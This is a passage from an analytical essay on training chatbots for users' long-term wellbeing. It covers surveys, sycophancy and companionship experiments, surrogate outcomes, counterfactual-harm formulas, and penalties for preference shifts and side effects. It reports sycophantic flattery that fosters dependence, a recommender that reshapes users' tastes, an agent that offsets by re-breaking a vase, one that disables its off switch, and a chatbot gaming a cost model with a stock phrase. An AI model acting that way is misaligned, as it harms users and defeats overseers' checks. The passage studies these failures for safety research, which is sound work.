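For studies of groups, Anderson and colleagues recommend questionnaires that psychologists already use, and they name two. One is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, for example that their life is close to ideal in most ways. The score is the sum of the ratings, from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point. Respondents apply their own idea of a good life, so this scale is closest to the preference account.

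The PERMA Profiler, which Butler and Kern published in 2016, is closer to a list of goods. The letters stand for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Respondents answer 23 questions on scales from 0 to 10, and each element's score is the average of three of them. The other eight questions cover negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness. The overall wellbeing score is an equally weighted average of the 15 element questions and the one on happiness, so if someone's relationships score falls from 8 to 5 while their positive emotion score rises from 5 to 8, their overall score stays the same.

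Psychologists designed wellbeing questionnaires to compare people or groups, and in a large group most of the random variation cancels out. A single user's score is much less informative. Suppose life satisfaction scores vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 4 points, for reasons such as work and health, and a month with a chatbot raises them by 0.4. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the month contained 100 replies that contributed equally, each reply added 0.004 of a point, and a trial of one reply would need about 16 million people per group. RLHF needs a score for every reply, so a questionnaire that is valid for the month-long trial can still give almost no information about which replies helped.

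### Three experiments on approval and its consequences

People's ratings of the conversation itself, such as how good or engaging it was, change much faster than measures of their wellbeing. But people may approve of a chatbot and act on its advice without being better off.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested this for personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot had safety instructions, instructions to give actionable advice, or personal information about the user.

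Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. But on a wellbeing score that combined ten questionnaires, the advice groups were 0.09 below the hobby group right after the conversation. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Personal information made people slightly more likely to follow the advice (77.7% against 73.6%) and slightly improved their wellbeing at follow-up, but did not raise it above the hobby group's.

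The experiment shows that advice on a personal problem did no more for people than a chat about gardening or football. It can't show how they would have fared without a chatbot, because the hobby group also spent 20 minutes with GPT-4o. Fewer participants may also have followed the advice than said they did, since nobody checked. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or no one. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between groups. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from AI when it came with a bad justification.

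Sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with or praise of the user, widens the gap between what users approve of and what is good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Half got a version that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved.

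People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% higher on having been in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the endorsing version higher. This risk became familiar in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

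However, Cheng and colleagues measured participants' judgements and intentions rather than their wellbeing. Believing that one was right can be pleasant, and the person who misses out on an apology is someone else. The experiment therefore shows no harm to the user on the feeling account of wellbeing, but a likely harm on an account that includes relationships. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from people who felt worse about themselves after the disapproving one, so whether that difference counts as harm done by flattery depends on the baseline.

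Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and did measure their health. They made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from one that was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings to one that was cold and formal. Each person in a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

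| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
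| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. A company that collected ratings after one conversation, as is usual, would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

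The results also depended on the rating question. Training on "how engaging was it?" would have favoured the warm versions, whereas "how helpful was it?" gave no reason to prefer them, so some forms of immediate approval are more misleading than others. The zero estimate for emotional health is also fairly precise, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, but it is an average over the general population after one month and gives little information about heavy users or people in crisis.

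### Signals that a developer could train on

Anderson and colleagues describe three types of training signal, and those that are easier to collect stay closer to the text. The easiest is a set of markers that a program can check in a single reply. These are whether the reply helps the user to tolerate an ambiguous situation instead of resolving it too early, whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective, and whether it keeps emotional support separate from agreement. For the man with the sister, a reply that sympathised with him about the argument but asked how she might take his absence would score well on the last two.

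The marker on perspective has some support. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person in the conflict. But a marker has to predict an outcome before it is worth training on. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users with poor outcomes, in which over 70% of messages showed sycophantic behaviour. Without the rate among users who were fine, we can't tell whether sycophancy distinguishes the two groups. Markers can also misclassify replies that users interpret differently. If people take a neutral answer as agreement, a program may count a reply as support without endorsement when the user understood it as both. Like any score for single replies, markers also miss habits that build up over months.

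The next option is a value model, which predicts how a conversation will turn out from the conversation so far. Developers train it on past conversations with known outcomes, such as how clearly users say they see their situation a month later. During training, the chatbot gets a reward after each reply equal to the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 5 out of 10 and moves to 5.6, 5.2 and 6.0 after three replies. The rewards are +0.6, −0.4 and +0.8. If the user's actual answer a month later is 4, a final reward of 4 − 6 = −2 brings the total to −1, which is the actual outcome minus the starting prediction.

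In this technique, potential-based shaping, the intermediate predictions cancel out. They help the algorithm work out which reply made the difference, but the real outcome still determines which conversation was best. This no longer holds when the real outcome is missing. If nine in ten users ignore the follow-up question, the prediction, including any errors, replaces the real outcome for those nine.

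The advice experiment shows how such errors could arise. People who followed the chatbot's advice had better wellbeing at follow-up than people who didn't, even in the group that got advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that motivated people both follow advice and improve anyway. A value model trained on these data would still predict better outcomes for users who comply, and so would reward the chatbot for getting users to comply. In another exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them. Training on predicted wellbeing could therefore reward flattery.

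The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by what users report afterwards and favouring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This avoids having to decide which reply deserves the credit, but outcome data are scarce. Kirk and colleagues collected 37,556 ratings of individual conversations but only one set of end-of-month health scores from each of the roughly 1,800 people who finished, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Ordinary users, who haven't signed up for a study, answer far fewer surveys.

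The labels are also very noisy, because the two conversations in a comparison usually involve people whose lives differ. Suppose a better style of conversation lowers regret by 0.2 points on average, while regret varies between people with a standard deviation of 2. If a developer assigns the styles at random and compares one conversation of each, the better style leads to less regret only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The developer would need thousands of pairs to learn even which of two styles is better.

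Measuring regret can also miss harm. A user whom the chatbot has convinced that he was right sees nothing to regret, so a follow-up survey could again favour the sycophantic conversation. Slow harms pose a related problem, according to Help Net Security, because the people who experience them often can't report them as they happen.

### Surrogates for outcomes that arrive too late

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with delayed outcomes. A cancer trial may end before anyone knows whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers measure tumour size instead, as a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of a long-term effect.

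The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened to them in the short term. The other covers people for whom both the short-term and the long-term outcomes are known, but not whether they had the treatment. From this second dataset, researchers estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results and a given background. That prediction is the surrogate index. The effect of the treatment on the index, measured in the experiment, then serves as an estimate of its effect on the long-term outcome. With a linear model this is:

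long-term effect ≈ b₁ · (effect on surrogate 1) + b₂ · (effect on surrogate 2) + …

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ come from a regression on the second dataset. In one example, the treatment is a smaller school class, the surrogates are maths and reading scores, and the long-term outcome is finishing high school. For wellbeing, this method would use data to estimate the relative weights of measures such as mood and sleep, which platform staff have usually set by judgement.

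The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as at random given people's backgrounds. The two datasets must be comparable, so that the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in both. And the treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, so that among people with the same short-term results and background, knowing who had the treatment doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. This last assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. Smaller classes might raise earnings through confidence or self-control, which test scores don't fully capture. Researchers can't detect this problem from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

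Suppose a chatbot raises people's mood by 1 point, and in past data each extra point of mood goes with 0.3 more wellbeing a year later. An index that predicts wellbeing from mood would give a gain of 0.3. But people who talk to the chatbot every evening also lose contact with friends, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.5, so the true effect is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The index misses this loss because it doesn't act through mood. Its prediction therefore has the wrong sign, and training on it would make the harm worse.

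A developer who thought of this could add contact with friends as a second surrogate. If people see their friends for two hours less each week, and each hour is worth 0.25, the index becomes 0.3 − 0.5 and gives the right answer. But the chatbot might also affect sleep, or people's confidence in their own judgement, as it did for Armstrong's patient. Someone has to think of each of these routes and then measure it separately.

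The 0.3 may be wrong too. Many people in the past data were probably in a good mood because they had just seen friends, so some of the 0.3 comes from the benefit of friendship. A chatbot that only lifts mood doesn't provide that benefit, so the same mood score now predicts less wellbeing than before. This breaks the assumption that the datasets are comparable.

Kirk and colleagues' trial comes close to a real case of a mood-based index making a wrong prediction. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood after conversations, so any index with a positive coefficient on mood would have predicted better emotional health, but there was no difference in emotional health after a month.

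The method has worked elsewhere. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, using 36 quarters of data from four places. They set aside the long-term results for one of them, Riverside, and estimated them from its early results and the experience of the other three. With six quarters of data, the estimates came close to the measured long-run effects, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller. They suggest building a "library" of surrogates that have passed such checks, so that researchers evaluating later job-training programmes wouldn't have to wait nine years for long-term results.

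That check was possible because researchers had already followed people for nine years. The chatbot experiments followed people for at most about a month, and companies often replace a model within a year. Training adds a further difficulty, because each round produces a slightly different chatbot, and a check on the earlier version can't rule out that the new one may affect people by different routes. The job-training programmes, by contrast, were similar enough that a surrogate that worked for three sites could work for the fourth.

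### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should start anyway, on a limited scale. They want every provider of a large language model to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. The user would choose the chatbot's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. In training, helpfulness, truthfulness and support for the user's agency would be separate targets, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation.

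The mode would also monitor patterns within a conversation, including repeated reassurance-seeking and dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, much like the woman who asks every night whether her friends are angry. The monitoring would help her only if it extended across separate conversations.

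One objection they answer is that training on general preferences is the right default. They reply that the default can stay, because it works well for coding and summarising. Keeping it makes the proposal easier to accept but limits what it can achieve. Few people use the optional controls on social media, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that told them they were right, so the people with the most to gain from a coach may be among the least likely to choose one.

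Another objection is that wellbeing is too hard to measure over time and that trying would invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues concede the difficulty, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which may affect people's lives just as much and which nobody audits. They ask for minimal, voluntary follow-ups. Their point about engagement shows that current practice isn't neutral, but not that follow-ups would be informative. Their more modest suggestion, to use follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only once validated, is much stronger. Randomly assigning a few thousand volunteers to the new mode or the old one could show whether the new mode helps on average, even though their answers would be far too noisy to score single replies.

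The reply on privacy is weaker. A program that detects months of reassurance-seeking needs a record of months of intimate conversations, which is hard to call minimal. Storing the record on the user's device might help, but Anderson and colleagues don't work out how to reconcile monitoring with privacy.

The charge of paternalism is that the developer would impose its own view of a good life on users. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent, because users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can leave whenever they like. They admit that labels and defaults can still steer people, and say that somebody should audit these too. Consent answers the worry about coercion, but the developer still has to make a judgement. A user who picks "coach" hasn't said how much a friendship is worth compared with a calm evening, so the developer must decide how the training objective weighs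 them. Ordinary chatbots also depend on a judgement of this kind, which is that the user's reaction in the moment is what counts.

The right to overrule the mode also works against its purpose. The woman might choose a coach on Sunday morning because she wants to stop asking about her friends, then overrule it at eleven that night because she is frightened. If the chatbot gives in, it puts her momentary wish ahead of her considered one, as it does now. If it refuses, it follows her earlier instructions but goes against what she is asking for. She could settle this in advance by choosing how firmly the coach should resist being overruled, which many people would find acceptable. Anderson and colleagues don't propose this, and without something like it, their answer to paternalism leaves the hardest cases largely unresolved.

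The last objection is that better product design would be enough, without changing training. Designers could add role buttons and reminders to an existing model, which is quicker and easier to govern than retraining. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against the design around it. A little evidence supports them. Luettgau and colleagues found that safety instructions in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice, although only 0.09% of its messages contained such advice, so there was little to reduce. Cheng and colleagues found that a more neutral tone didn't weaken the effect of sycophantic content on people's judgement.

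Kirk and colleagues changed how strongly a model sought a relationship by adjusting its internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. People found the colder versions less engaging at first but came to like them more over the month. This is a deeper change than adding a button or a reminder, but it takes much less work than a new training objective and doesn't require measuring wellbeing for each reply. A provider could offer such versions to volunteers now and compare groups using the questionnaires, which are well suited to that.

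## Choosing the baseline against which harm is counted

Even an accurate wellbeing score shows harm only in comparison with a baseline, and the designer has several to choose from.

Suppose a man with a job interview in the morning rates his mood at 6 out of 10, spends an hour with a chatbot and then rates it at 5. Without the chatbot, he would have spent the hour worrying and ended at 4. If the chatbot had given the best reply available to it, which was to suggest ringing his brother, he would have ended at 7. Let H be the baseline mood minus his actual mood after the hour.

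| Baseline | Baseline mood | H |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 6 | 1 |
| No system | 4 | −1 |
| The best available action | 7 | 2 |

The same hour counts as a harm under two of the baselines and a benefit under the third. Only the 6 and the 5 were observed, and the 4 and the 7 are guesses about how the evening would have gone otherwise.

In a plain weighted sum, the choice of baseline may make no difference to training. The baseline is the same whichever reply the chatbot gives, so changing it shifts every total by the same amount. The choice matters when the objective counts losses but gives no credit for gains, so that H is max(0, baseline − mood). With a baseline of 6, a reply that leaves the man's mood at 5 incurs a penalty of 1, and one that leaves it at 6 incurs none. With a baseline of 4, neither reply incurs a penalty, so they differ only in task score. The baseline also affects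 which replies a limit on H rules out. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the chatbot's actual reply under the first and third baselines but allow it under the second.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The "no system" baseline is close to what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that compares the action with a default action the designer specifies. The default can be something other than doing nothing.

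The formula needs a structural causal model. In the simplest version, this has a context x (what is true of the person beforehand), an action a and an outcome y. A fixed function computes the outcome from the context, the action and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out, such as an allergy nobody knew about. To find out what would have happened, a program first works out which values of the noise fit what did happen. It then keeps those values, swaps the action for the default action ā, and recomputes the outcome. The harm is:

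h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and U is the person's utility. The harm h is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, averaged over those outcomes, counting cases in which they would have been worse off as zero. The system then maximises U − λh.

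Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both leave 80 patients in 100 alive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while treatment 2 kills 20, half of whom would have recovered without treatment. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

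The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. In general, the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of harm in return for an equal amount of benefit. With the penalty, it will accept an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

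### Why outcome data can miss harm

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of natural recovery. The harm would be 0 if every allergic patient would have died without treatment, and 0.2 if every one would have recovered. A trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it in every case, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

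Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome that occurred, as the reward and cost models in RLHF do. Two worlds can have identical outcome statistics for every action, yet differ in which of two actions with equal expected utility is more harmful. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both worlds, so in at least one of them it fails to prefer the less harmful action. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for every factual objective there is some change of environment after which maximising the objective can cause needless harm, even if the system retrains in the new environment.

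The theorem shows that such environments exist, not that they are common. The counterfactual objective avoids the problem only if someone supplies the right causal model. The two worlds produce the same data, so a system that had to learn its model from outcomes would face the same problem. Knowledge of the mechanism can help. In the medical example an allergy test would be enough, but no comparable test shows how a chatbot user's evening would otherwise have gone.

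The investment example makes a better case for the formula in practice. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her the $80 back. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never adds the free $10, whatever the penalty's weight. It enlarges the investment when the weight is low and cancels it when the weight is above about 0.003, because the penalty counts the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that subtracts counterfactual harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, adds the $10 only when the weight exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20.

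### What a lower dose gains and gives up

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a published model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a harm penalty and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. They report that lowering the dose somewhat below the optimum could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by 2%, or halve the harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%.

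The 90% reduction in harm is small in absolute terms because the harm was tiny to begin with. The parameters Richens and colleagues list imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. The reduction therefore gives up 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of average harm. About four in a thousand patients would do worse on 19.3 mg than on no drug, and about one in a thousand would on 17.3 mg. A doctor could reasonably prefer the lower dose, and Richens and colleagues argue that medicine calls for a large λ, but the preference comes from giving harm a weight of 100.

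Nobody received these doses as part of the study. The utility covers only symptoms, so the calculated harm excludes side effects. The calculation also assumes that the random part of a patient's progress would have been the same on and off the drug, and no trial can test that assumption.

### Who decides what the default is

The formula takes the default action as an input. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues argue that people usually imply a default when they ask about harm. If a bystander leaves a sick stranger untreated, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander has failed to help but has done no harm. If a doctor ignores guidelines that require treatment, the default is the treatment, so the doctor has done harm. A chatbot that overlooks a user's mention of an overdose could be judged like the bystander or like the doctor, depending on what people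 think it owes its users.

Comparing with what would really have happened can also excuse too much. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve, a better thief, would have stolen $2. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, Alice has left Bob a dollar better off. A social media company could similarly argue that its teenage users would otherwise have spent the evening on a worse app. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which makes the harm $1. But in a second case, where Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they count the full consequences. The two cases have the same causal structure, so the choice between the two calculations has to come from a moral judgement.

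*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when another action could have left them better off. The man with the interview is unharmed if the default is 5, but harmed if it is 6, because a better reply existed.

Richens and colleagues object that this approach amounts to comparing an action with the best one available, which would make treatment 1 harmful. Of every 100 patients who receive it, 16 die but would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 also kills 16 patients per 100 whom another option would have saved, so this baseline counts the two treatments as equally harmful. They accept that it suits some cases, such as when a doctor can tell in advance which treatment a patient needs.

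### Penalising a feed for changing its users' tastes

A recommender can raise engagement by changing what people want so that they are easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) designed a penalty for this and tested it only on simulated users.

The experiment represents each simulated user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle. The closer the two directions are, the more the user values the item. At each step the recommender shows a selection and the user picks an item, usually one that matches well. The user's preferences then move towards whatever the expected feed will satisfy most easily. Users' preferences start near 130°. The researchers made choices more predictable around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender gains by moving preferences there. They built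 in this incentive deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often it arises in real feeds.

The recommender can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 ten-step records of what users saw and chose. The model learned to infer a user's preferences and to simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The method requires a known rule linking preferences to choices, and for real people somebody would have to guess that rule.

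The penalty compares the user's current preferences with two baselines that the researchers call "safe". One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the same user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. For each item the user picks, the penalty is its value under current preferences minus its value under the safe ones. Subtracting both penalties from engagement and collecting terms gives:

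maximise the average of r(current) + ν₁ · r(initial) + ν₂ · r(random)

where r is the item's value under each set of preferences. The recommender therefore does best with items that suit the user now and would also have suited the person they were, and the person they would have become. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, which is the same as subtracting a third of each penalty. They trained short-sighted recommenders, which consider only the next choice, and long-horizon ones, which consider the whole sequence.

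| Value of the chosen items under | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

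Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but it achieved this by changing users' preferences so that they chose things they would not have liked before. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines, and engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would agree.

The higher total is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained on that total. A harder test used only the learned model of users during training. The penalised long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 in total on the simulated users' true preferences, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company without access to true preferences could therefore have seen that the unpenalised recommender was worse,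 but could not have measured the difference accurately.

The random baseline also has a weakness, because a random selection reflects whatever people have uploaded. On a platform full of diet videos, the "natural" drift would be towards dieting.

### Side effects and the vase that goes back on the belt

Carroll and colleagues' safe preferences play the same role as baselines in earlier research on robots' side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a side-effect penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

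d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R is between 0 and 1. It is higher when the agent needs fewer steps to get from one state to another, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty measures the options the agent has lost compared with the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" compares three baselines in small grid worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised for any irreversible change, including changes it didn't cause. In one world, this led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt just as a hungry customer was about to eat it.

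Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this interference but can cause offsetting, in which an agent undoes a good effect to return to the baseline. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent was penalised at every step while the vase stayed intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. A chatbot could have a similar incentive to undo its help if it were rewarded when a lonely user joined a choir and then penalised daily for every difference from the life he would have led without the chatbot.

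The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Rescuing the vase is then penalised once, when it happens, and putting the vase back does not cancel the penalty. To account for delayed effects, the program simulates the future with and without the latest action, so that putting a vase on the belt is penalised for the breakage that follows. In the sushi and vase worlds, relative reachability with this baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting.

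Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the same baseline with a different measure, attainable utility preservation:

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect on side goal i after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the side goals, compared with doing nothing. The side goals can be random, and in the grid worlds five were enough to prevent side effects.

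Attainable utility preservation penalises increases in an agent's ability to pursue other goals as well as decreases. An agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and when Turner and colleagues penalised only decreases, the agent disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every difference also discourages desirable changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the penalty weight λ while the system runs to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the designer still has to specify the baseline action.

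Stepwise inaction can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment would crash the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, by the sixth month, silence would leave the woman who asks a chatbot about her friends every night frantic, so one more reassurance looks kind by comparison. Each night's comparison starts from the dependence that earlier nights created. Comparing with her life without the chatbot would count that dependence, but that baseline can cause offsetting if the penalty covers improvements.

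Both measures also concern what the agent can do rather than how anyone feels, so a chatbot could make a user miserable without losing any of its own options.

### When the change is growth

People also change for the better when they learn languages, give up smoking, recover from depression or drop opinions they had never examined. A penalty on all change would discourage a system from helping with any of this. Carroll and colleagues warn against a recommender that actively keeps preferences static, which their first baseline alone would produce. They added the second, which uses random recommendations, because tastes shift naturally, but random recommendations rarely teach anyone much.

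Suppose a teenager joined a video platform for football and has since become fascinated by astronomy. An astronomy lecture is worth 0.9 to her now, would have been worth 0.1 when she joined, and would be worth 0.3 if she had watched random videos. The corresponding values for a football clip are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The lecture ranks higher on engagement alone. With the three terms weighted equally, the clip scores 2.0 and the lecture 1.3, so the feed steers her back to football. If her new interest were online gambling, a penalty that produced the same scores would be working as intended. The formula includes only the size of the change, so it treats the two cases alike.

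The penalty could count only changes for the worse, but the designer would then need an account of wellbeing to identify them. Asking the teenager doesn't fully solve this, because the feed helped form the preferences she would use to judge the change. Asking her in advance would mean relying on her judgment before she had ever seen an astronomy lecture.

Using the distance more modestly avoids much of the problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation. If a feed were moving thousands of users towards the same narrow set of tastes, as the unpenalised long-horizon recommender did in their simulation, staff could examine those tastes before deciding whether to intervene. This requires human judgement in each case, but the teenager can keep watching her lectures in the meantime.

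## Why optimising an imperfect penalty can leave users worse off

Once a developer has chosen a baseline and a way to score harm, training lowers the score. Users benefit only if actual harm also falls and they don't lose more in other ways. Researchers have identified several conditions under which lowering the score doesn't benefit users, and a few rules for how far a developer can optimise an imperfect score.

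### When part of the penalty pays for error

Suppose measured harm is true harm plus a random error. Across the answers a chatbot currently gives, true harm has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 1.5, and the two are independent and normally distributed. True harm then accounts for 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the variance in measured harm, a share statisticians call the reliability. If the developer selects answers whose measured harm is 3 units below average, their true harm is, on average, only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units below average. The other 1.8 units are error that made the answers look less harmful than they are.

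A larger λ increases both parts of the reduction in the same proportion. Suppose that reducing measured harm by m units lowers the task score by m²/2, so that each further unit lowers the score by more than the last. The total is then highest at m = λ. Raising λ from 1 to 3 triples the reduction in true harm, from 0.4 to 1.2, but multiplies the loss in task score by nine, from 0.5 to 4.5.

If users would give up 3 points of task score to avoid one unit of true harm, setting λ = 3 takes the harm score at face value and leaves them 0.9 points worse off than no penalty would. They avoid 1.2 units of true harm, which is worth 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 points to them, but lose 4.5 points of task score. The best weight scales the 3 by the harm score's reliability of 0.4, giving λ = 1.2, which leaves users 0.72 points better off than no penalty. With this cost curve, taking the harm score at face value is worse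 than ignoring it whenever its reliability is below 0.5.

True harm still falls at every λ in this example, because the developer is selecting among existing answers, and the errors in their harm scores are unrelated to their true harm. A model in training can also learn to write replies that the cost model scores too low. Suppose the cost model gives a lower harm score to any reply that ends with "but trust your own judgement". The chatbot that reassures a woman every night about her friends could add those words to each reply, which might lower measured harm by 2 units without changing her dependence. The words barely affect the task score, so adding them improves the training objective even when λ is small. If they made the reassurance feel more responsible and she asked for it more often, true harm would rise while measured harm fell.

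The result is also worse if the error has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a harm score is exactly right for 98.5% of answers and wrong by 10 units for the other 1.5%, with too high and too low equally likely. The error variance is still 1.5 and the reliability is still 0.4. With normal errors, answers that score at least 6 units below average have true harm that is, on average, at least 2.4 units below the mean. With the rare large errors, nearly all such answers were scored 10 units too low, and their true harm is about average. A developer who knew only the reliability couldn't tell these two situations apart.

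### Leaving out something that people value

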